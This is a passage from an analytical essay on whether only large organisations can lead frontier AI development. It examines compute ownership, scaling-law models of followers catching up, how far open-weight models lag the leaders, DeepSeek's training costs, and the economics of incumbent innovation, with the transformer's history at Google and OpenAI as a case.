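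A developer with little compute can make up for it by copying only while someone else is ahead. Copying may help it come close to the leader, and the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls over time, but to lead it would need a better method. The fourth premise is therefore partly right for anyone trying to lead with today's methods. Good researchers can get more from a given amount of compute, but no organisation has recently led the field with very little of it.

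### Two companies that rented their way to the front

OpenAI and Anthropic are the main counterexamples to the claim that an organisation must already be large to take the lead. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 and soon raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They released their first Claude model in early 2023. Google owned far more compute than either company throughout, and had worked on AI for longer.

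Outside funding can let a young company spend far more on computing than it earns. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2024 was about $2.5 billion, more than six times its revenue of $386 million. It could not have stayed near the front of AI development if it had needed to pay for compute out of sales. It relied on investors who funded it based on the future they expected, and on cloud companies that were willing to rent it chips.

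But both companies started when leading was much cheaper. Hardware costs for the whole development of GPT-3 were about $4 million, which many universities could have raised. As each generation became more expensive, OpenAI raised more money and could show investors its last model when seeking funds for the next. A company founded today has to persuade investors to put in billions before it has anything to show them. Safe Superintelligence has managed this, but few founders have its chief scientist's reputation. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that a leader need not start large, but it isn't evidence that the same route will remain open at ten or a hundred times the price.

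### Compute and the quality of models

If having more compute were enough, ranking developers by compute would give the same order as ranking them by the quality of their models. Ranking them by the compute they own does not come close to this. Epoch AI lists Google as the largest owner, followed by Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, while OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear. A better measure is the compute a developer can use, rather than what it owns. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of usable compute at the end of 2025 with its judgement of the same developers' models in May 2026. Agentic coding means writing software over many steps with little supervision.

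| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100 equivalents (90% interval) | Source of the compute | Standing of its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rents nearly all | One of the top two |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Parent company | Behind the top two in agentic coding, but still in contention |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rents nearly all | One of the top two |
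| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly parent company | Trying to catch up |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own | Not placed |

Anthropic did better than its compute would suggest. It had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI and probably less than Google DeepMind, yet its models outperformed DeepMind's in agentic coding. The order at the top has also changed quickly. Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributed this partly to model quality, since users disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. In October, the top five entries on the Artificial Analysis index were within four points of one another.

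Meta's position is harder to explain by compute alone. It owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but used much of it to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Its laboratory may have had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but was still trying to catch up. In April 2026 Meta raised its capital spending plan for the year to as much as $145 billion, and its shares fell more than 6% because investors saw less return on its spending than on Google's.

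These comparisons are weak evidence. The intervals for DeepMind's and Anthropic's compute overlap so widely that Anthropic may have had more. The figure for Anthropic is also indirect, because it starts from an estimate that OpenAI gave its investors in a memo about its rival. Epoch AI allowed for this with a wide interval and checked the result against the size of a large Amazon data centre in Indiana that Anthropic uses. The judgement of model quality is based mainly on coding, and Google might rank higher on a different task.

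Even so, the pattern roughly fits the scaling law. OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five. If each had used all its compute for a single training run like those in Hoffmann's data, the difference in loss would have been about 0.04, which a better method or better data could outweigh. But all five had at least half a million H100 equivalents. Huge amounts of compute seem to get a developer into the leading group, but its rank within that group depends largely on other things.

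### How far the backers' size counts

A defender of the large-leader view can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic were not really small by the time they reached the front, because giant companies were funding them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reported that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and that they have conditionally promised up to $35 billion more. In June, Fortune (2026) put Google's stake at roughly 14% and Amazon's in the mid-to-high teens. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with pledges from Musk and other donors, but it took Microsoft's money from 2019 and later Amazon's and Nvidia's.

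Anthropic depends on large technology companies for sales as well as investment. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing models. Reuters calculated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025 (*Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026). They can also see Anthropic's prices and could favour their own products. Anthropic warned investors that these relationships might "adversely affect our access to compute".

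Renting on this scale also increasingly resembles buying. Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $269 billion over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amodei has said that a company could go bankrupt if it misjudges the growth in demand by a year. A small developer can avoid that risk by renting a few thousand chips for a month, but that would not be enough to reach the frontier of AI.

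All this supports the view that a leader needs large organisations to do business with it, but it doesn't make the leader and its backers one organisation. Google has its own laboratory and models, and would presumably have preferred to lead with those. It invested in Anthropic without deciding what Anthropic should build, and if Anthropic had failed, Google's own compute would not have produced Claude. If we counted a company as large because its investors were, nearly every successful startup would be a large organisation, and we would learn very little from the claim that large organisations lead.

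The backers also compete with each other. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and in 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a direct rival, up to $15 billion a year to rent one entire data centre and part of another. Amazon and Google's $41 billion is less than a third of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by the middle of the year. It then raised more through its public share sale and private placements worth $26 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Lenders have also begun to fund Anthropic's computing. In one deal, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion, most of it backed by the chip maker Broadcom, to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic.

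A single backer would therefore find it hard to stop a developer in Anthropic's position, but several acting together, or a government acting on all of them, might succeed. Hyperscalers rent out their chips because it is profitable. If one of them believed that transformative AI was close and worth more than any rent, it might keep the chips for its own laboratory once its contracts allowed. Anthropic's experience is weak evidence about what would happen then, since none of its suppliers has yet had such a strong reason to refuse it chips.

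### Access to resources, or size beforehand

The argument holds up only as a claim that whoever leads with methods like today's needs access to enormous resources. The scaling law, the cost of research and the compute behind every current leader all support this. It doesn't follow that the leader must already have been large. OpenAI and Anthropic are counterexamples to that as a general rule, because they became leaders without first being giants, although they needed giant companies to sell to them.

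For the next few years the difference may not matter much. If OpenAI or Anthropic begins the project that produces transformative AI in 2027, the builder will have been large at the start. A newcomer's chances depend more on the market for chips and capital than on the scaling law. They would get worse if the leading developers came to use most of the world's compute, or if its owners stopped renting it out. They might improve if investors lost patience with the leading developers and the hyperscalers were left with more data centres than they could fill, because compute would then be cheap and a newcomer would need less money to test a good idea.

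## Whether followers with less computing catch up

A developer with little compute can come close to the leader by copying. Followers regularly reach levels of performance that the leader reached earlier, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are narrowing the gap between their best models and the leader's best model of the same date. They rarely overtake a leader that has far more compute, which a small developer would have to do to be the first to build transformative AI. An organisation that wants to lead in using AI may need only last year's performance at a low price.

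### Falling costs help the leader too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses the formula p = f_a(f_h(i)) to describe how capabilities spread. The money invested in training is i, f_h converts it into computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance, p. Better chips improve f_h, and algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result improve f_a. The cost of training a system to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

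Each year, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same amount of money also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The leader has the most to spend, so it can stay ahead while others reach the performance it had earlier.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today. If the cost falls threefold a year, it will reach $1 million in about 4.2 years. If it falls sixfold a year, this will take about 2.6 years. A startup could then afford to train a capability that is now affordable only to a giant. But a leader still spending $100million would by then have 100 times the effective compute (operations adjusted for the efficiency of the methods) that the capability requires. If the leader also raised its spending by a factor of 2.4 a year, as leading developers have done since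 2016, it would have nearly 4,000 times the required amount after 4.2 years.

Both rates of decline are plausible. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If chips also do 1.4 times as much work per dollar each year, the cost of reaching that performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 to 7.4 a year.

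Followers can catch up if performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that task. Pilz and colleagues note that the leader may still keep its customers if it has built its model into products they already use.

### The argument for a shrinking gap

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's advantage shrinks because each improvement costs more than the last. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both follow a simplified version of DeepMind's scaling law:

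L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L is the loss, C is effective compute, and L₀ is the floor, here 1.7. A is 1070 and α is 0.155. Both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. Better chips multiply their effective compute by 1.4 a year and better methods by 2.8, which together makes 3.9. The leader also raises its spending by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years the difference in loss is:

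Gap = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

C₀ is the compute both developers had at the start. The gap rises at first, then shrinks towards zero because each of its terms does. The table shows what these figures imply, and its last column shows how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level of performance.

| Years since the start | Follower's spending | Leader's spending | Gap in loss | Follower's lag |
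|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,000 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 5 | $1,000 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | $1,000 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $1,000 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The gap in loss peaks after about 3.3 years and then falls, so from then on the follower is catching up in the quality of its predictions. But its lag, measured in years, keeps growing.

The leader can't keep up this growth in spending, because after twenty years a single run would cost over $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output. This doesn't seriously weaken the argument, since the gap would still shrink by about 19% a year if the leader stopped raising its spending.

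Gundlach and colleagues make two other assumptions that matter more, that every developer gets the same improvements in methods and that both models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether their conclusion holds for systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, because such systems can go beyond imitating people and may have no comparable floor. Leading developers now rely heavily on this kind of training.

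Their check against real models gave mixed results. The gap in test scores between the best models overall and the best of those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had closed quickly. But when they grouped models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen. This difference makes sense because a customer on a fixed budget benefits from training that someone else paid for. Gundlach and colleagues used a ninefold yearly fall in the price of using a model as a cautious estimate. This evidence gives more support to the idea that small organisations can catch up as users of AI than as developers.

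### When small differences matter

A small gap in loss or test scores can be a large gap in practice. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, by Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), works out when this happens. The team includes all three people who made the earlier argument. The paper considers two developers who start with the same compute, C₀. Each year, one multiplies its compute by b and the other by a smaller factor, a. If P(C) is performance with compute C, a measure of performance is "meek" when P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) goes to zero as the number of years, t, grows. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach that limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of C, which is extremely slow.

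The same system can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. Suppose an AI system must complete many steps in a row without a mistake. If it gets 99% of steps right, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of finishing a 138-step task. The better system leads by only half a percentage point on a test of single steps, but it can do tasks twice as long. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that a developer needs roughly 90 times as much training compute to halve the error rate, so a leader with that much compute can do long tasks that its followers can't.

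How much a computing disadvantage matters depends on the task. A cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so anyone who only wants to beat human players doesn't need a data centre. But when two chess programs play each other, the stronger one can keep winning. Pilz and colleagues expect the same in financial trading and lawsuits, where a slightly better system can take most of the reward.

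In Gundlach and colleagues' equations, the follower gets ever closer to the leader but never passes it. Even if they are right that the gap narrows, their argument gives no reason to expect a small developer to build transformative AI first.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models offer the best evidence on real followers, because anyone can test them and most of their developers have much less compute than OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests to measure the capability lag, which is the time a follower takes to match the first model to reach a given level of performance. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of three months. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 was four months, with an average gap of 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The one-month change is too small to show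 a trend.

The choice of tests can make a bigger difference. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, some of them unpublished, the model was about eight months behind. CAISI works for a government that competes with China, but it committed to its tests before it knew the results. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth.

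In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how well GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, and earlier closed models could carry out cyberattacks. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it had narrowed on cyber tasks.

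But these figures show how old a leading model was when a follower matched it, not how long followers will take to match today's leader. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in capability from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. In July a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, was still well behind the leaders, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a different set of cyber tests, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

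The most recent estimates also disagree. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind. Amazon owns far more compute than Moonshot can use, so a compute shortage can't be the main reason for every lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models' lag might grow to nine months. It said Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2. The index's method had recently changed, which accounts for some of that gap.

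A steady lag of several months is still impressive, because the lag of a follower on a fixed budget would grow every year, as the table shows. Open-weight developers must have raised their spending, learned from the leaders, or both. Their record is therefore evidence of what well-funded followers can do, but much weaker evidence that a group with $1,000 could keep up.

For users, the lag matters less once a model is good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the first widely noticed open-weight rival, DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, did almost no economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich. The research firm RedMonk thought that open-weight models became good enough for practical use between April and July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.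 Open-weight models can also be very cheap. One long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek became the standard example of a cheap follower because it put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million in a December 2024 technical report. A month later it released R1, a model built on V3 that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Nvidia's shares then lost nearly $600 billion in value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

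DeepSeek got its figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers the main training on 14.8 trillion tokens, an extension that let V3 handle longer documents, and a small amount of final tuning. DeepSeek stated that it leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips, which DeepSeek owned. At $30,000 each, they would have cost about $61 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. The figure also excludes the extra training for R1, though DeepSeek later put this at only $294,000.

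The fair comparison for V3's cost is the cost of another model's final training run. GPT-4's run cost about $40 million by Cottier and colleagues' method, or perhaps $80 million at cloud rental rates. V3 came out 21 months later and cost about a fourteenth as much at rental rates, so the cost fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. V3 was also better than the original GPT-4 on most tests, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell somewhat faster. Even so, DeepSeek's result was roughly in line with the trend in efficiency.

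Some of the saving came from V3's design. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its main training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took more than six times as many. V3 is a good example of the access effect because DeepSeek used much less compute to pass a level that had been the best in the world less than two years earlier. But DeepSeek didn't overtake OpenAI, and it was already a well-equipped company when it began.

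Later models fit the same pattern. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier, and used about one eighty-sixth of the estimated training compute. This comparison probably overstates how much less compute followers usually need. The estimate of Grok 4's compute is speculative. Grok 4 also seems to have been unusually inefficient, since GPT-5 beat it with much less compute too.

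### How methods and chips reach followers

DeepSeek built on years of published research and published its own methods. OpenAI, by contrast, described the data and design of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that efficiency improvements now spread mainly when staff move between companies.

Much of the know-how may already be widespread. AI techniques are often simple once someone has found them, and engineers outside the leading companies can list plausible fixes for a known weakness. To keep a system on course through a very long task, for example, they might have it summarise its earlier work, give it a searchable memory, or train it on longer tasks. If most competent engineers lack only the compute and the wish to compete, any breakthrough would soon have many imitators. But developers still need expensive experiments to learn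 which ideas work, so widespread know-how is a better reason to expect many followers than to expect a small organisation to lead.

Followers can skip some of these experiments through distillation, which means training on a leader's answers, but the leading companies have begun to make this harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and several developers hide the reasoning that their models write out before answering. Tom's Hardware cited a report that DeepSeek was struggling with these measures. Several Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

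Cheaper chips also help followers, if they can get them. In late 2026 the US government tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases because it didn't have enough chips. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether chips or distillation mattered more, because chips became scarcer and distillation became harder at about the same time.

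If leaders keep more of their methods secret, followers will improve more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their long-run conclusion still holds as long as followers make some progress. But the long run could then be decades away, and transformative AI might arrive first.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The estimates above assume that a better method saves every developer the same proportion of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues implied that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed important innovations from small models one by one and searched the literature for the effects of others. Together, these innovations explained an improvement of less than 100 times.

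Most of the missing gain seems to come from one design change. Around 2017 developers began to replace the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, which underlies nearly all of today's language models. The researchers trained both at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The new design raised the scaling law's exponent α, so developers with large budgets gained far more than those with small ones. Small models therefore improved much more slowly than the usual estimates suggest.

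This weakens the case for the developer with $1,000, whose methods may improve by much less than 2.8 times a year. It matters less for a company like DeepSeek, which trains at a scale where the transformer's advantage is already large. The evidence covers only one period and depends heavily on one invention. The next important method might help small developers as much as large ones.

### Training spread over many sites

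A follower might also try to combine chips in many places instead of building or renting one large data centre. In ordinary training, chips exchange their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a way to avoid this in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each site trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps, then the sites combine their changes and all continue from the same updated model. In a test with eight groups of chips, this method worked as well as ordinary training and used 500 times less communication.

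In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1 at sites on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and learned from one trillion tokens, so the training took about 6 × 10²² operations. DeepSeek had used about 55 times as many for V3, and OpenAI about 350 times as many for GPT-4 nearly two years earlier. Both the runs spread across distant sites and the leaders' runs have grown since then.

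The method lets developers spread training across several sites, but they still have to pay for the chips. In its basic form, each site must also hold a complete copy of the model, so home computers can't be used to train a large one. Large companies can use the same techniques, and Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centres in 2023. Scattered training could help a group that can't get enough chips in one place or wants to avoid notice, but it doesn't clearly favour small developers over large ones.

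### What it would take to overtake

Improvements that everyone shares don't change who is ahead. A follower with less compute can overtake the leader only if it has a method the leader lacks or the leader uses its compute badly. Anthropic made up for a moderate shortage of compute, but a larger one is much harder to overcome. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute must be more than two years ahead in its methods to match the leader, and one with a hundredth must be about four and a half years ahead.

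A small developer would also have to keep its discovery secret for long enough to use it. Leaders can read its papers, hire its staff and study its models, just as followers do with leaders. A leader that learned the new method could apply it with ten or a hundred times the compute. A small developer's best chance is therefore a method that the large ones see but choose not to pursue, or one that it can turn into a finished system before they notice.

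## Whether large organisations find and back new methods

A small developer might have a method that its larger rivals lack, either because they didn't think of it or because they knew about it and put their money elsewhere. Economists have long studied why established firms pass over new ideas, though mostly in older industries such as pharmaceuticals and disk drives. The best-known case in AI is the transformer, which researchers at Google invented and OpenAI turned into a leading product.

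### What an established firm gains from a new product

Suppose a company earns 100 a year as the only seller of a product. A better product would earn 150 a year for a company with no competitors. If a newcomer sells the better product while the incumbent still sells the old one, the newcomer earns 70 and the incumbent's profit falls to 50.

An incumbent that sees no threat gains only 50 from the better product, because it gives up 100 to earn 150. The newcomer has no old product to lose, so it gains the full 70 and should be willing to spend more on the research. Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962, and economists now call the incumbent's weaker motive the replacement effect. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys the large literature that followed.

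In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made the argument for pre-emption, pointing out that a threat from a newcomer changes how much an incumbent gains by innovating. If the newcomer will certainly bring out the better product unless the incumbent does so first, the incumbent earns 150 by getting there first and 50 otherwise. Being first is therefore worth 100 to the incumbent, while the newcomer would spend no more than 70, so the incumbent can outbid it. The difference of 30 arises because one seller earns 150, but two competing sellers earn only 120 between them.

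Most incumbents can't be sure what newcomers will do, so the table also includes a case in which the incumbent thinks there is a 40% chance that a newcomer will release the product if the incumbent doesn't.

| Chance that a newcomer succeeds if the incumbent waits | Incumbent's expected profit from waiting | Incumbent's gain from owning the new product | Newcomer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 70 |
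| 40% | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Certain | 50 | 100 | 70 |

The newcomer has the stronger motive below 40%, and the incumbent has it above 40%. An incumbent may therefore neglect a good method simply because it doesn't take its challengers seriously.

### Assumptions that change the answer

In this example the old product keeps some of its value. A method that led to transformative AI might make the old product worthless, in which case a successful newcomer would earn 150 and the incumbent nothing. If the incumbent saw an even chance of this, it would expect to earn 50 by waiting. It would therefore gain 100 from owning the new product, while the newcomer would gain 150. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) replied to Gilbert and Newbery with a model in which invention depends partly on luck, and found that the incumbent invests less than its challenger. Gilbert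 notes that the incumbent can invest more if the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, in some cases more than twice as much as the newcomer.

Gilbert and Newbery treated research as an auction, in which the highest spender is sure to win a patent that shuts everyone else out. In AI research, by contrast, spending more improves the odds of finding a method but doesn't guarantee it, and this uncertainty favours newcomers. However, competitors can often copy the method later, which favours large firms, because the discovery may then be worth most to a firm that already has many customers and can use it on a large scale immediately.

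The incumbent in the example also starts with no competitors, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another. If OpenAI turned down a better method, it could expect a rival to adopt the method and take its old profits anyway. The replacement effect should therefore be weaker for OpenAI today than for a search engine with few serious rivals.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured the opposing motives by fitting a model to data on hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998, when the industry moved to new generations of drives. Incumbents had strong reasons to pre-empt newcomers and could innovate more cheaply, but they were slower to do so. Reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and newcomers. This supports Arrow's argument, though the figure depends on the model and comes from a single industry.

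Incumbents have also paid for research and then left the results unused. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) gives the example of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. The monopoly's profits funded basic research with no immediate commercial use, but AT&T held back the answering machine, the speakerphone and the fibre-optic cable because it feared they would harm its business. A legal settlement in 1956 required it to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge, and later inventions building on them outside telecommunications rose by 15%.

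### Why large firms prefer improvements

Large firms spend heavily on research, but studies have often found that they get fewer inventions per dollar than small firms. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, showed that this need not mean they are bad at research. A large firm can spread the cost of an improvement over everything it sells, so it has reason to pursue projects that a small firm would drop. Its average output per dollar falls because it also takes on these less productive projects.

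Clancy and Dyèvre's *Big firms have different incentives* illustrates this with cars. A process that cuts the cost of each car by $1 is worth $10,000 to a company that expects to sell ten thousand cars, and $1 million to one that expects to sell a million. Similarly, an AI method that cut compute costs by 1% would have saved OpenAI about $163 million on its reported cloud bill for 2025, but would save a laboratory with a $100 million bill only $1 million.

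A new product can bring in new customers, so its value depends less on the firm's present size than the value of a process improvement does. *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (1996), also by Cohen and Klepper, makes this distinction and adds that process improvements are harder to sell to others separately. Large firms should therefore put a larger share of their research into processes than small firms do, and Clancy and Dyèvre report that both patent data and older surveys of American firms fit this prediction.

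The effect of size on research productivity is less clear. *Large Firms Actually Are Good Innovation Too* (2016), from the Washington think tank ITIF, summarises work by Knott and Vieregger. They estimated that a firm with 10% more revenue gets only 0.14% more from its research spending, and found that radical innovation declines with size. ITIF's *Large Firms' Innovation Advantage Stems from Greater Commercialization Capabilities* (2022) describes another study, which found that large firms earn higher returns mainly because they are better at bringing inventions to market. Their inventions were of lower quality on average, and their advantage shrank where small firms could easily sell or license their own inventions.

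Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) compared American inventors who changed jobs to join large, old firms with similar inventors who joined young ones. Those at the large firms went on to file about 6% fewer patent applications and earn about 13% more. Large firms may have asked them to work on things that don't lead to patents, or the two groups may have differed in ways the data didn't capture. Either way, a 6% gap is too small to suggest that talented people stop inventing when they join a large firm.

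This evidence suggests that large AI developers will be very good at making existing models cheaper and better. It also suggests that a small developer has a better chance with a method that would require starting over rather than building on those models.

### When the parts are familiar but the arrangement is new

A firm that wants to adopt a new method may still do it badly. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguished knowledge about a product's parts from knowledge about how they fit together. A maker of ceiling fans already knows about motors and blades. If it starts making small portable fans, it can use the same kinds of parts, but the motor's size, the housing's weight and the airflow now affect one another in new ways. Henderson and Clark called this kind of change an architectural innovation.

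They thought such changes were hard for established firms because a firm organises itself around its product. Its engineers work in groups that match the product's parts, know whom to ask about familiar problems, and learn to ignore questions that the old design already settled. These habits save time until the design changes, when the engineers may not notice which of their assumptions are no longer true.

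Henderson and Clark tested the idea on companies that made machines for printing circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They collected data on every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four architectural changes, and each time a new entrant took the lead. In nearly every case the old leader had invested heavily in the new design, so lack of interest can't explain why it lost the lead.

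Kasper Instruments had about half the market in 1973. Its machines pressed a stencil against the wafer to print, and a mechanism separated the two only while the operator lined them up. Newer machines held the stencil slightly above the wafer during printing so that neither was damaged, which required an exact gap. Kasper treated this as a minor extension of its product and slightly modified the old mechanism. The new feature worked poorly, so customers rarely used it. Canon designed its machine around the gap and took over the market, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

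But Kasper was a small company and Canon was a large, established camera maker. So was Nikon, which took the lead in the last of the four changes. The study is good evidence that leaders struggle when a design changes, but much weaker evidence that small organisations benefit, because a newcomer to a market can be a large company from a neighbouring one.

A similar change could disrupt today's AI developers. They divide their staff among collecting text, running one large training job and tuning the resulting model. A system that learned continuously from its own experience might use the same chips and much of the same mathematics but need a different division of work. OpenAI and Google might then have the right specialists but be slow to combine their work.

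### Small teams and disruptive work

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, looked for an effect of team size on the kind of work people produce. They used more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, most of them from between 1954 and 2014. Their measure of disruption asks whether later work cites a paper alone or together with the older papers it built on:

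D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. A score of 1 means that all of these later works cite the paper instead of its references, and −1 means that they all cite both.

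Disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one person to fifty, with the average score dropping by 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents. A lone author was as likely as a team of five to write one of the most cited 5% of papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. Teams of ten did better on citations but worse on disruption. Much of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the work of the same scientists in teams of different sizes, so the effect isn't just due to unconventional people preferring to work alone.

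Later researchers have found serious problems with the measure. When a paper has a long reference list, later authors are more likely to cite one of its sources, which lowers its score even if its ideas are just as new. Reference lists have grown, as have teams. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, allowed for this and found that team size had only a very small negative effect, which became positive for teams of eight or more. Holst and colleagues (2024) found another flaw when they examined a related claim that science is becoming less disruptive. If a database is missing a paper's references, the formula gives that paper a perfect score as soon as anyone cites it. So the pattern Wu and colleagues found may be real, but its size is doubtful.

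Even a strong effect would be weak evidence about whether small organisations will lead in AI, because a company with 100,000 employees can set up teams of five. It may not give such a team the compute to follow up its idea, but that depends on how the company chooses among its projects.

### The transformer at Google and OpenAI

A small team inside a very large organisation developed the transformer. Its eight members, most of them at Google, published it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They were working on machine translation, and their network could process all the words of a sentence at once instead of one after another, which made much better use of the chips. They trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips, a total of 672 hours of chip time, which many university departments could have afforded.

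OpenAI released its first GPT model a year later. The model was a transformer with 117 million parameters, trained to predict the next piece of text. Google, which had invented the transformer, used it too. In October 2018 it released BERT, a transformer that was good at interpreting text, and within about a year it was using BERT to improve its search results. Cohen and Klepper's argument would predict this, since even a slight improvement was worth a great deal to a company that handled billions of searches a day.

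Google also built chatbots. It described Meena in 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but didn't release them to the general public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it became one of the fastest-growing products ever. Clancy and Dyèvre suggest that Google had invested too little in this kind of AI because it would draw revenue away from search advertising, which made up more than half of its parent company's revenue in 2022.

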